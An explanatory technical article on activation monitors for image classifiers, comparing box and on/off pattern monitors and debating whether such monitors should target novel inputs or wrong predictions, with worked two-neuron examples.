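# Novelty detection and misclassification detection in activation-based neural network monitors

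## How an activation monitor is built and when it warns

An activation monitor is software that runs beside a trained neural network. It reads numbers that the network computes internally, compares them with a record made from the training data, and warns when they fall outside that record. Researchers have developed such monitors mainly for networks that interpret camera images in settings where mistakes are dangerous, such as classifying traffic signs, picking out the car ahead on a motorway, or finding the runway during a landing. During operation, nobody supplies the network with the correct answer, so errors have to be inferred from indirect evidence, such as the network's internal activity.

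### The classifier and its activations

A classifier assigns each input, for example an image, to one class from a fixed list. A neural network does this in layers made up of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes the result through a simple function. The usual choice in this literature is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x), which keeps positive values and replaces all others with zero. A layer's activations are the values it produces for one input, so a layer of 40 neurons yields a vector of 40 numbers. The last layer produces one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

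A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so a network trained on the ten digits will label a picture of a shoe as a digit, and it may do so with high confidence. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, trained networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and then fed in 10,000 pictures of clothing. The networks classified about 4,000 of the pictures as some digit with a probability above 0.95. Classifiers commonly compute these probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. The probabilities therefore sum to one over the known classes, which leaves no share for "none of these".

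An activation monitor checks a layer inside the network instead of the network's output. The designer usually picks a layer close to the output, because late layers tend to represent high-level features rather than raw pixels. After training, the designer runs the training data through the network again and records the activations at that layer, class by class. A new image will almost never reproduce a recorded activation exactly, so the designer enlarges the recorded activations into a set that also covers their neighbourhood, called the abstraction. At run time, the monitor tests whether the new activation belongs to this set. If it does not, the monitor raises a flag; otherwise, the prediction goes through.

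Two designs from 2018 and 2019 still supply the basic forms. They differ in what they record and in how they generalise from it.

### On/off patterns and the margin γ

In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) reduce each activation to a single bit, which is 1 if the neuron's value is above zero and 0 otherwise. A watched vector (0.7, 0, 2.4, 0) becomes the pattern 1010. They treat a positive output from a ReLU neuron as a sign that some feature is present and a zero as a sign that it is absent, so the pattern is a rough list of the features in the image.

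For each class, the monitor stores the patterns of all training images in that class that the network classified correctly. It then adds every pattern within a Hamming distance of γ from a stored one, meaning that the two differ in at most γ positions. Setting γ = 0 adds nothing, and γ = 1 adds every pattern that differs from a stored one in a single bit. The resulting set is called the γ-comfort zone of the class.

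Their example starts from a single recorded pattern, 001. At γ = 1, the zone contains 001, 101, 011 and 000. If we extend the example, the zone soon fills this small space. At γ = 2 it contains every pattern except 110, and at γ = 3 it contains all eight, so the monitor can never warn. In a real layer, the zone covers a much smaller share of the possible patterns. The layer they monitored in their digit classifier has 40 neurons, and at γ = 2 the zone around one recorded pattern contains 821 patterns out of roughly a trillion.

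A training set can contribute thousands of recorded patterns, each with its own neighbourhood. The monitor stores them in a binary decision diagram, a graph that represents a set of bit strings by merging their common parts. A lookup follows the graph one neuron at a time, so its time grows at worst linearly with the number of watched neurons, however many patterns the set contains. Widening the set also takes little computation. The software allows either value at one bit position, does this separately for each position and takes the union of the results.

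The diagrams become unwieldy beyond about 200 neurons. For larger layers, the monitor covers only the neurons that matter most to the class in question, judged by how strongly the class score responds to a small change in each neuron. If the monitored layer sits directly before a linear output layer, this sensitivity is just the connecting weight. The paper's monitor for stop signs reads a quarter of the 84 neurons in its layer. The other neurons can take any value without causing a flag.

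If γ is too small, almost every new image counts as unfamiliar, and if it is too large, none does. The authors raise γ step by step on a validation set, which consists of labelled images that were not used in training and should resemble those the system will receive in operation. They look for a value at which an image outside the zone is also likely to be misclassified. Errors therefore influence how far the stored patterns are widened, even though the patterns themselves contain no information about errors.

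### Boxes of activation values

Activations of 0.1 and 10 look the same in an on/off pattern. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019; presented at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2020) uses the activation values instead. Its monitor records the smallest and largest value that occurred for each neuron in the watched layer. These ranges form a box with as many dimensions as the layer has neurons. Storing a box takes two numbers per neuron, regardless of the amount of training data.

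A single box per class would often cover too much space. If the activations of a class form two separate clouds, a box around both also covers the empty space between them. The method therefore first splits the recorded vectors of each class into clusters using k-means, an algorithm that groups vectors around k centres. It increases k until another cluster improves the fit by less than a threshold τ, and then draws the tightest box around each cluster. The abstraction of a class is the union of its boxes.

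At run time, the network predicts a class, and the monitor checks whether the activation vector at the watched layer lies in at least one of that class's boxes. If it doesn't, the system outputs "do not know" instead of the class. If several layers are watched, each has its own monitor, and the prediction passes only if all of them accept it. A designer who wants fewer warnings can enlarge the boxes by a factor, which the paper also writes as γ, though it is unrelated to the Hamming margin.

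Boxes are also fast to check. In Henzinger and colleagues' comparison on MNIST, checking 10,000 test images took 2 seconds with boxes on four layers and 17 seconds with the pattern monitor on one layer. Building the boxes took 8 seconds and building the pattern monitor took 48, but the 8 seconds evidently omits clustering, which is listed in their runtime table as taking about 159 seconds. On a layer of 84 neurons, the pattern monitor ran out of memory at 8 gigabytes before it was complete, though they monitored the whole layer rather than selecting neurons as described above.

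### A worked example with two boxes

The box paper explains its method on a network small enough to compute by hand, and the slides for the conference talk, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2020), also titled *Outside the Box*, give the weights. An input has two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The watched layer has two neurons:

n₁ = max(0, −0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂)

n₂ = max(0, 0.3x₁ + 0.6x₂)

There are two classes, A and B. The score for A is 1.1n₁ + 0.2n₂, and the score for B is 0.1n₁ + 0.8n₂.

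The four training inputs of class A produce the watched vectors (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). With a single cluster, the box for A spans the minimum to the maximum of each coordinate, which gives [0.30, 0.52] × [0.45, 0.51]. The five training inputs of class B give the box [0, 0.04] × [0.27, 0.39] in the same way. The network classifies all nine inputs correctly.

Now three new inputs arrive. The slides contain the first two; the third follows from the same weights.

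| Input | Watched vector | Score A | Score B | Prediction | Box monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.7) | (0.50, 0.51) | 0.652 | 0.458 | A | silence |
| (0.2, 0.3) | (0.20, 0.24) | 0.268 | 0.212 | A | flag |
| (0.633, 0.533) | (0.30, 0.51) | 0.432 | 0.438 | B | flag |

For the first input, 0.50 lies between 0.30 and 0.52, and 0.51 equals the upper bound of the second range, which counts as inside, so the monitor accepts the prediction. For the second input, both coordinates are too low for A's box, so the monitor raises a flag even though the network predicts A by a clear margin. The example doesn't show whether A is correct for the second input. The monitor has no access to the true class and only compares vectors with ranges.

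A pattern monitor with γ = 0 would not warn on any of the three new vectors. Every recorded vector of class A has two positive entries, so the stored set for class A contains only the pattern 11. The stored set for class B contains 11 and 01. All three new vectors also give 11, which is in both sets. An example with two neurons is not a fair test of a method meant for dozens, but it does show that converting values to bits discards their magnitudes.

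### Which class, and which training inputs

In the third row of the table, the vector (0.30, 0.51) is a corner of A's box, so it lies within the abstraction of a known class. But the network scores B slightly higher, and the monitor checks only the boxes of the predicted class. It flags the vector because B's box does not contain it. A monitor that pooled the boxes of all classes would have accepted the vector.

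Both original designs compare the activation with the abstraction of the predicted class. A flag therefore means that the activation does not match that class, and an activation that is ordinary for one class can be flagged when the network predicts another. The 2023 tutorial that reported the clothing experiment simplifies both monitors by using one set for all the training data. A monitor built that way would miss these mismatches.

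Both designs also record watched vectors only from training inputs that the network classified correctly. Suppose the training data of the small network had included one more input of class B, (0.5, 0.55). Its watched vector is (0.34, 0.48), and the network would have classified it as A. If the monitor had recorded this vector under its true class, B's box would have grown from [0, 0.04] × [0.27, 0.39] to [0, 0.34] × [0.27, 0.48], crossing the gap between the classes and overlapping A's box. If the monitor had recorded it under the predicted class, it would have treated the activation of a known mistake as normal for A.

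How much this exclusion matters depends on the monitor's purpose. Henzinger and colleagues say in a footnote that it is not crucial for detecting novel inputs, although their monitor missed fewer cases with it in their experiments. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor to the box monitor that counts how many neurons leave their ranges instead of giving a yes or no, and treats the exclusion as optional. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for a runway detector with boxes built only from correct detections.

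The number of excluded inputs is usually small. The digit classifier of Cheng and colleagues reached 99.34% accuracy on its training data, which leaves about 400 of MNIST's 60,000 training images out of the record. Even so, excluding them means that the abstraction records only activations from correct classifications. The monitor can detect that a new activation differs from these, but it cannot identify an error as such because it stores no examples of errors.

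### Two readings of a flag

Cheng and colleagues take a flag to mean that the training data do not support the decision. In their introductory example, the network classifies a motor scooter as a car. The activation pattern is not among those recorded for cars, so the monitor reports that the decision may be problematic. They propose passing this information to the part of the vehicle that combines several sensors. They also suggest that, over time, developers can treat frequent flags as a sign that road conditions have drifted away from the training data. In *nn-dependability-kit*, a toolbox for the safety engineering of driving systems, Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg (2018) give the monitor the same role within a structured safety argument. They say the system should warn when a decision lacks "prior similarities in training", because the true answer is unavailable in operation.

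A decision that lacks support from the training data could still be correct. But the 2018 paper also reports what share of the flagged validation images the network had misclassified. This share ranged from about a tenth to just over half, depending on the task and on γ.

Henzinger and colleagues treat a flag as a sign of novelty, meaning that the input belongs to a class the network never learned. In their experiments, they train a network on some of the classes in a dataset and test it on all of them. They explicitly exclude the task of detecting wrong predictions on inputs from known classes, which they call failure prediction and describe as complementary to their own task.

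Later work blurred this distinction. *Into the Unknown* (Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger, 2020), a follow-up that also aims to detect novel classes, defines a monitor as a function that assesses whether a prediction is correct, and a warning as the suspicion that it is not. The 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes the pattern monitor as a detector of out-of-distribution inputs, a term it calls ambiguous. Dario and colleagues instead class box monitors as detectors of model errors, and want researchers to evaluate them by whether the model's prediction was correct.

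## Novel inputs, shifted inputs and wrong predictions

A flag on a correct prediction is a false alarm if the monitor is meant to catch wrong predictions, but it may be a success if the monitor is meant to catch unfamiliar inputs. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) formally defines both purposes, which makes it possible to say exactly where they differ.

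### Two sets and two ideal monitors

The definitions assume an oracle Ω, a function that returns the true answer for every possible input x. For a classifier, Ω(x) is the true class, and f(x) is the class the network f predicts.

The in-distribution domain D_ID contains all inputs that come from the same distribution as the training data. All other inputs are out-of-distribution (OOD). An ideal OOD monitor m* outputs 1, meaning a flag, for exactly those:

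m*(x) = 0 if x ∈ D_ID, and 1 otherwise.

The model scope D_f contains all inputs on which the network is correct:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}.

Inputs beyond it are out-of-model-scope (OMS), and the ideal error monitor flags exactly those:

m_f*(x) = 0 if x ∈ D_f, and 1 otherwise.

D_ID depends on the training data, so two networks trained on the same images have the same ideal OOD monitor. Model scope is specific to each network. Two networks with different weights will probably make different mistakes, and retraining a network changes its scope even if the data stay the same.

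The model scope does not always include all the training data. A network used by Guérin and colleagues misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Those images are clearly in-distribution, so an ideal OOD monitor would not flag any of the 127 errors.

Guérin and colleagues stress that out-of-distribution (OOD) and out-of-model-scope (OMS) detection are two ways of evaluating a monitor, not two kinds of monitor. A researcher can evaluate the same box monitor either way by changing which test inputs it should catch.

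### How an input can be out-of-distribution

An input is from a novel class if the network's list of classes doesn't include its true class. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a driving system that has no class for dogs.

Under covariate shift, the input looks different from the training data, but its true class is still one of the network's classes. The cause may be a failing sensor that adds noise or dead pixels, or a change in the environment, such as fog or nightfall. Ferreira and colleagues distinguish this from semantic shift, in which the object itself has unusual attributes or appears in an unusual situation. Their examples are people in winter coats, when the pedestrian detector was trained in summer, and an overturned truck. The true label remains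 valid in these cases too, so the network's prediction can still be right or wrong, as under covariate shift.

A network can still classify a novel input correctly when the novelty is a covariate shift. For example, Guérin and colleagues show a photograph of a cat, brightened until it is badly washed out, that the network still labels "cat". But a network always misclassifies inputs from a novel class, such as clothing shown to a digit classifier, because the correct answer is not among its outputs.

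Researchers disagree about how to categorize adversarial attacks, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network fail. Guérin and colleagues list them as a kind of OOD data, whereas Dario and colleagues treat them as a source of errors on in-distribution data.

### Combining novelty, activations and errors

An activation monitor tests whether the activation lies outside the abstraction of the predicted class, not whether the input is OOD or the prediction is wrong. These three yes/no properties give eight combinations, all of which can occur. Splitting the OOD inputs into covariate shift and novel classes gives twelve combinations, two of which are impossible because the network can't correctly classify an input from a novel class.

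The examples below are invented. They assume a classifier with the classes "car", "pedestrian" and "cyclist", trained on road images taken in dry daylight.

| Input | Activation | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | inside | a car in daylight, labelled "car" | a cyclist half hidden by a parked car, labelled "car" |
| In-distribution | outside | a car seen from a rare angle, labelled "car" | a crouching pedestrian, labelled "cyclist" |
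| Covariate shift | inside | a car in light rain, labelled "car" | a cyclist in fog, labelled "pedestrian" |
| Covariate shift | outside | a car at night, labelled "car" | a pedestrian at night, labelled "car" |
| Novel class | inside | impossible | a van, labelled "car" |
| Novel class | outside | impossible | a dog, labelled "pedestrian" |

An ideal OOD monitor would flag the last four rows, and an ideal error monitor would flag the right-hand column. A real activation monitor flags the rows marked "outside", which need not match either ideal. The definitions guarantee only that the monitor never flags the training images whose activations were used to build it.

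The two ideal monitors disagree in two cases. The first is covariate shift with a correct prediction, which Guérin and colleagues call model generalisation. An OOD monitor rejects these valid predictions, which reduces the system's availability (how often it is ready to do its job). The second is an error on an in-distribution input, which an OOD monitor accepts, making the system less safe. Considering only novel classes removes the first disagreement but not the second.

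The small network with two boxes from the previous section can produce a silent in-distribution error. The network mistakes the class-B input (0.5, 0.55) for A. If this input arrives during operation, its watched vector falls inside A's box, so the monitor accepts the wrong answer.

Experiments have also found OOD inputs with familiar activations. *TERMon* (2026) describes a monitor for small devices that checks whether a handful of features computed from the network stay within their recorded ranges. At a false-positive rate of 1.03%, the monitor flagged 13.6% of the OOD inputs, which were photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. The features of the other 86% or so stayed within range.

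*Situation Monitor* (2024) describes a monitor for object detectors that had difficulty recognising vans and trucks as novel when the known class was "car", because their features resemble those of cars. The paper treats this as intended behaviour, since the monitor is not supposed to count such similar objects as OOD. Under Guérin and colleagues' definitions, however, a van labelled "car" is OOD and its label is wrong if "van" is missing from the list of classes.

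### Where the training distribution ends

D_ID has a simple definition but no clear boundary. Guérin and colleagues show this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, truck and ship. They brightened the test images in steps and measured one network's accuracy at each step. Accuracy fell from 0.937 on the original images (factor 1) to 0.804, 0.552 and 0.379 at brightness factors 2, 3 and 4.

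Are the images at factor 2 out-of-distribution? They look different from the training images, but the network still gets four out of five right. The answer matters for how good an ideal OOD monitor appears. Take a test pool with 10,000 images at each of the four levels. From the published accuracies, the network makes 13,280 errors on this pool, and a monitor that separates OOD from in-distribution images perfectly would then perform as follows:

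| OOD begins at factor | Predictions flagged | Share of flagged predictions that are wrong | Share of all errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30,000 | 42% | 95% |
| 3 | 20,000 | 53% | 80% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 62% | 47% |

Each row describes a perfect OOD monitor with a different threshold for what counts as OOD. Raising the threshold from factor 2 to factor 4 halves the share of errors the monitor catches, although the network and the images stay the same. Even with the lowest threshold, the monitor misses the 630 errors on the original images.

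One way to set the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs is to use the range of conditions in training. In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) did this for a simulated emergency braking system. They trained its perception network with a rain parameter between 0 and 20 and treated anything above 20 as OOD. Of 200 simulated episodes, 108 stayed within the range and 92 went beyond it. The rule is clear and easy to repeat, but an image at 19 hardly differs from one at 21, and exceeding 20 doesn't by itself make the network fail.

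Guérin and colleagues mention another option, calling a set of images OOD if the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, the brightened images would become OOD at factor 3. Fixing a threshold removes the ambiguity but changes the meaning of OOD. The label now depends on the network and applies to a set of images, so it cannot be used to decide whether to accept a single prediction. It would suit detecting a drop in performance over a period of operation.

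A purely geometric test, which counts an input as in-distribution if it lies within the convex hull of the training data, works less well. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex region that contains them all; in two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that in more than about 100 dimensions, even ordinary test images almost never fall inside the hull. For points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if the number of points exceeds roughly 2^(d/2)/d, which is about eleven trillion at d = 100.

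They also tested the internal representation of a trained network, which is closer to what an activation monitor reads. They picked a few of the representation's 512 dimensions at random. With 10 dimensions, 92% of the CIFAR test images lay inside the hull of the training images. With 20 dimensions, 21% did, and with 30, none did. If every input outside the hull counted as OOD, nearly every input would be OOD, including the test images on which networks do well.

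But a point outside the hull can still be close to it. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that test images lie much closer to the hull of real training images than random points lie to a hull of random points. A box monitor can also accept points outside the hull, because the tightest single box around a set of points contains their hull and usually a good deal more. In the two-box example, the vector (0.50, 0.51) lies outside the hull of A's four training vectors but inside A's box, so the monitor accepts it.

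In practice, researchers conventionally treat the test images that come with the training set as in-distribution. They take OOD images from another dataset or from classes left out of training, or create them by corrupting the test images. This gives every image a definite label, but the label depends on how the researchers assembled the test.

### When it is unclear whether a prediction is wrong

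Guérin and colleagues present model scope as the unambiguous alternative, since a prediction either matches the ground truth or doesn't. That works when the ground truth is clear, but their brightness example includes a photograph of a dog so washed out that they ask whether it is still a dog.

They raise this as a problem for OOD detection, because the answer decides whether the image is a shifted dog or something without a valid label. It is also a problem for model scope, because if the network answers "dog", the prediction is correct under one view and wrong under the other. The oracle Ω always returns an answer, which hides this difficulty. Model scope is still better defined than D_ID, because most images have an obvious label, while whether an image belongs to D_ID is a matter of choice for whole families of images.

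Checking only whether the predicted label is correct does not show whether an error matters to the system that uses it. Cheng and colleagues' network wrongly labelled the motor scooter "car", so the input lies outside the model scope. The system may still brake correctly if it uses the prediction only to brake for vehicles ahead, but the mistake could matter if it also uses the label to predict how the vehicle will move.

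Ferreira and colleagues mention a detector that mistakes a tree for a street lamp, which might not change the vehicle's behaviour. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) point out that mistaking a speed limit of 30 for a limit of 20 is less serious than mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit of 30. D_f includes both errors without distinguishing their severity.

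For object detectors, evaluators must choose how closely a detection has to match the true object to count as correct. A detector draws a rectangle around each object, and evaluators score it by dividing the area it shares with the true rectangle by the total area the two cover. A common threshold for a correct detection is 0.5, but Dario and colleagues chose 0.7 for their runway detector because landing requires more precise localisation. A rectangle that scores 0.6 is therefore within the model scope at a threshold of 0.5 but outside it at 0.7.

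### The case for novelty as the target

There are two good reasons to target only novel classes, as Henzinger and colleagues do. The network has no correct answer available for an input from a novel class, so whenever a monitor correctly identifies such an input, the network's prediction is wrong. Developers also learn little about these errors from ordinary testing, because a labelled test set shows how often the network confuses the classes it was trained on but contains no examples of classes that nobody thought to collect.

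*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020), a later paper on pattern monitors, makes a similar argument for self-driving cars. A network can be expected to work well only on inputs similar to its training data, and a car on open roads will sooner or later meet a "black swan". The car therefore needs a way to detect inputs far from the training data. This view of run-time monitoring remains common. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) lists checking that new inputs are sufficiently similar to the training distribution as the first role of OOD detection during operation.

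Knowing that an input is novel can also help the system choose a response. Ferreira and colleagues point out that, after detecting a novel class, the system should not count on getting a better estimate of the right class. If the image is only noisy, it may be able to remove the noise or switch to a backup sensor. A warning that the prediction is wrong doesn't by itself distinguish these two cases.

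Henzinger and colleagues designed their monitor to detect novelty, but their scoring is less strict than that aim. In the key to their plots, a flag counts as a true positive whenever the prediction is wrong, whether the class is novel or known, and as a false positive whenever the prediction is right.

### The case for error as the target

Guérin and colleagues argue that the purpose was always to catch errors. In their view, researchers adopted OOD detection as a proxy because they assumed that a network handles correctly only the kinds of inputs covered by its training data, and all of those. But a network may generalise beyond its training data and may also fail on inputs the data cover. In their experiments, even a perfect OOD detector missed some errors in most cases.

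In their evaluation paper, Guerin and colleagues state the assumptions behind scoring a monitor by how well it detects OOD inputs. The network must be trustworthy on all in-distribution data, and nobody should ever use it on other data. Whether an input is dangerous must also not depend on which network processes it. Few networks meet the first condition, since almost all make errors on their own test sets.

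Guérin and colleagues argue that the network's errors can be measured without a proxy, because researchers can run the network on labelled test images and count the errors directly. They want evaluations to keep OOD data but to score the monitor by whether each of the network's predictions was correct. The later survey agrees and recommends testing against every threat that a safety analysis identifies, because a monitor may detect errors well under one threat and badly under another.

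Other papers take similar positions but keep the name "out-of-distribution (OOD) detection". In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Averly and Chao (2023) define the task relative to the deployed model, as detecting the examples it cannot predict correctly, whatever the cause. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) redefines "in-distribution" to mean the images on which the model's prediction meets human expectations, so a misclassified but otherwise ordinary image counts as out-of-distribution. Readers comparing results on "OOD detection" therefore need to check which definition each experiment used.

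Errors may themselves be only a proxy for harm, as in the scooter example. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) targets only the errors that matter most in its setting, those where an object detector misses a person. It adds a second, general-purpose model because some failures leave the detector's internal features looking normal. A monitor that only compares activations with its record cannot detect these failures.

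A monitor can pursue both targets. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) treated them as related problems and used the highest softmax probability for both. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) gives a mathematical reason to distinguish them. For systems that may decline to answer, it proves that the best strategy must trade off detecting misclassified inputs against telling in-distribution inputs from OOD ones. Methods that output a single uncertainty score don't represent this trade-off. The result weakens the case for choosing one target for every system, but it doesn't establish how much weight each should get.

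### Sorting monitors by what they read

Dario and colleagues sort monitors into three categories by the data each monitor examines and the problem it addresses.

| Category | What it reads | What it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| ODD monitor | operating conditions, often from additional sensors | use outside the conditions the system was designed for |
| OOD monitor | the input itself or data about it | inputs unlike the training data but within the design conditions |
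| OMS monitor | the network's internal activations or outputs | signs that the network is failing |

ODD stands for operational design domain, the specified conditions under which the system is meant to work. For the runway detector, these include clear daylight and a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles along the approach. The system can use rules to check such conditions before the network processes the image. For simplicity, Dario and colleagues draw the in-distribution domain as lying wholly within the ODD. However, only 7,868 of their 12,212 training images met the ODD, and they removed the rest before training.

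Dario and colleagues place box monitors and pattern monitors in the OMS category, whatever their designers intended, because these monitors read internal activations, which depend on both the input and the network. If an activation is unusual, the input may be unlike the training data, or the network may have misinterpreted an ordinary input, and the monitor can't distinguish the two cases. They conclude that researchers should not call such a monitor an OOD detector and should always evaluate it by whether the network's predictions were correct.

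The premise is sound, but it supports only part of the conclusion, that a flag doesn't prove the input is novel. It doesn't show that a flag proves the prediction is wrong. If nobody can trace an unusual activation to the input, nobody can trace it to a fault in the network either, and the prediction may well be right. Calling box monitors OMS monitors is best understood as a decision about how to evaluate them. That decision agrees with Guérin and colleagues, though they had used the terms OOD and OMS only for evaluation settings, not for the monitors themselves.

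### The objection that nobody can observe model scope

Model scope is a difficult target in practice because checking whether an input belongs to it requires the true answer, and a system that had the true answer would not need the network. Dario and colleagues call the definition "purely theoretical" for this reason. Ferreira and colleagues call the same obstacle the oracle problem and note that developers therefore have to record the data and label it afterwards.

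This rules out checking errors directly at run time, but it doesn't favour OOD detection, because the boundary of D_ID is no easier to observe in operation. A monitor has to estimate either set from indirect signs. The objection is stronger for testing, because a researcher needs the true class of every image to test error detection, but only needs to know which dataset each image came from to test OOD detection.

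The work needed to find the wrong predictions depends on the kind of input. Inputs from novel classes need no checking, because every prediction on them is wrong. Artificially corrupted images keep their original labels until the corruption destroys the content, as with the washed-out dog. Photographs taken in real fog have to be labeled by someone. Developers can reuse those labels after retraining, since the true class doesn't depend on the network, but they have to run the new network on the images to count its errors.

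## Why wrong predictions go unflagged and right ones get flagged

A box monitor can accept a wrong prediction and flag a right one within the same small area of activation space. The two-neuron network from the first section shows both failures. Its box for class B is [0, 0.04] × [0.27, 0.39]. Suppose two more inputs arrive, and suppose their true classes are as follows:

| Input (rounded) | Watched vector | Score A | Score B | Prediction | True class | Box monitor |
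|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.744, 0.211) | (0.02, 0.35) | 0.092 | 0.282 | B | A | silence |
| (0.583, 0.208) | (0.05, 0.30) | 0.115 | 0.245 | B | B | flag |

The first vector is well inside B's box, so the monitor accepts a wrong prediction. The second exceeds the first neuron's upper limit by 0.01, so the monitor flags a correct one.

### Errors land among correct predictions

The network computes each class score as a weighted sum of the activations in its last hidden layer. It predicts B when 0.1n₁ + 0.8n₂ is greater than 1.1n₁ + 0.2n₂, which simplifies to n₁ < 0.6n₂. B's region is the set of activation vectors that satisfy this inequality. With more classes, the region of a class contains the vectors for which its score is the highest. Each comparison with another class's score gives the region one flat edge.

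When the network labels an input B, the input's vector lies in B's region, whether the label is right or wrong. The vectors recorded for B also lie there, because the monitor records vectors only from correctly classified inputs. The monitor can therefore catch an input wrongly labeled B only if its vector falls in a part of the region that B's boxes don't cover.

The monitor checks an input against the box for its predicted class, because it has no access to the true class. Guérin and colleagues argue that the network's representation of a misclassified input is probably unlike that of other members of its true class. In the example, (0.02, 0.35) is far outside the box for its true class, A, but the monitor checks the box for B.

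Henzinger and colleagues base their monitor on the assumption that the layers near the output respond similarly to inputs of the same class and differently to inputs of different classes. If a wrong prediction still falls inside the abstraction, they conclude that the abstraction is too coarse, since no training input should have produced a vector nearby. However, the assumption itself often fails for confident misclassifications. The silent error in the table is 0.02 away from (0.02, 0.33), a recorded vector of class B. No two of B's recorded vectors are that close to each other, so a monitor strict enough to exclude the error would have to reject almost every new input.

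Other errors go unflagged because they fall near the boundary between two decision regions. The vector (0.31, 0.50) is inside A's box, and the network predicts A, but only by 0.441 to 0.431. A box monitor doesn't measure how close the scores are, so it misses this error, while a monitor that thresholds the gap between the two highest scores would flag it.

That difference seems to matter for ordinary mistakes. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared many ways of scoring how far to trust an image classifier's prediction. Simple scores computed from the output probabilities detected misclassifications best in both main designs for image classifiers, convolutional networks and vision transformers. On the convolutional networks, scores based on the geometry of the activations became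 more competitive as the test images moved further from the training data. The comparison doesn't locate individual errors, but its ranking is what one would expect if many in-distribution errors lie near a boundary between classes, among familiar activations.

### Space the abstraction fills in

A monitor's abstraction also covers activations that the training data don't support. A box limits each neuron separately, so it accepts any combination of values that are individually within range. In their tutorial, Cheng and colleagues give the example of two neurons that rise and fall together. The recorded vectors form a narrow diagonal band, but a vector far from the band can still be within both neurons' ranges.

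The box for class A has the same weakness on a small scale. The convex hull of its four recorded vectors is a triangle that covers 41% of the box. The remaining 59% includes combinations that no training input came close to producing, such as (0.50, 0.46), which has a high first value and a low second one.

The empty share of the box grows quickly with the number of neurons. If the recorded vectors filled a ball, the tightest box around it would be 79% full in two dimensions but only 0.25% full in ten. The data can therefore occupy very little of the space the monitor accepts. These percentages are not miss rates, because real activations don't spread evenly through a box.

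A box is also sensitive to extreme values, because its limits are set by the most extreme training activations. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that these activations are closer to those of mildly novel inputs than to those of in-distribution inputs. The paper is about monitors that measure distances, but the finding matters for boxes too, because if a few extreme training images push the limits outwards, mildly novel inputs with similar activations may fit inside.

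Pattern monitors accept more than the recorded vectors because they ignore magnitudes and then add neighbouring patterns within the margin γ. Even without a margin, B's two stored patterns, 11 and 01, cover every vector with a positive second value. A pattern monitor would therefore flag neither input in the table, avoiding the false alarm but still missing the error.

Henzinger and colleagues also tried a tighter shape, the "octagon", which is a box with additional diagonal limits on each pair of neurons. Octagons would cut off the empty corners in the tutorial's illustration. The researchers expected them to detect more novel inputs but also to raise more false warnings. On MNIST, boxes on four layers detected more novel inputs and raised fewer false warnings than octagons on one layer, and took 2 seconds instead of 121. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shape, because the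 number of layers also differed, but the researchers also write that their trials with more precise abstractions were not convincing.

### When the layer no longer holds the difference

Some errors are impossible for any abstraction to separate from correct predictions, however well it fits. In the small network, the inputs (0.8, 0.1) and (1.0, 0) both produce the watched vector (0, 0.30). The first neuron's weighted sum is −0.08 for the first input and −0.20 for the second, and the ReLU turns both into zero. The network labels both inputs B. If the first belongs to B and the second to A, no monitor that reads only this layer can flag the second without flagging the first.

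Let q(v) be the share of inputs with watched vector v on which the network's prediction is wrong. A monitor that reads only v must treat all these inputs alike. If it flags them, it wrongly flags the share 1 − q(v) that the network predicted correctly. If it doesn't flag them, it misses the share q(v) that the network got wrong. Its error rate on these inputs is therefore at least the smaller of q(v) and 1 − q(v).

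Adding the network's confidence doesn't help, because the network computes its final scores from the same vector. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about novelty detectors that rely on class scores. If novel and familiar inputs overlap in the last hidden layer, they also overlap in everything the network computes from it.

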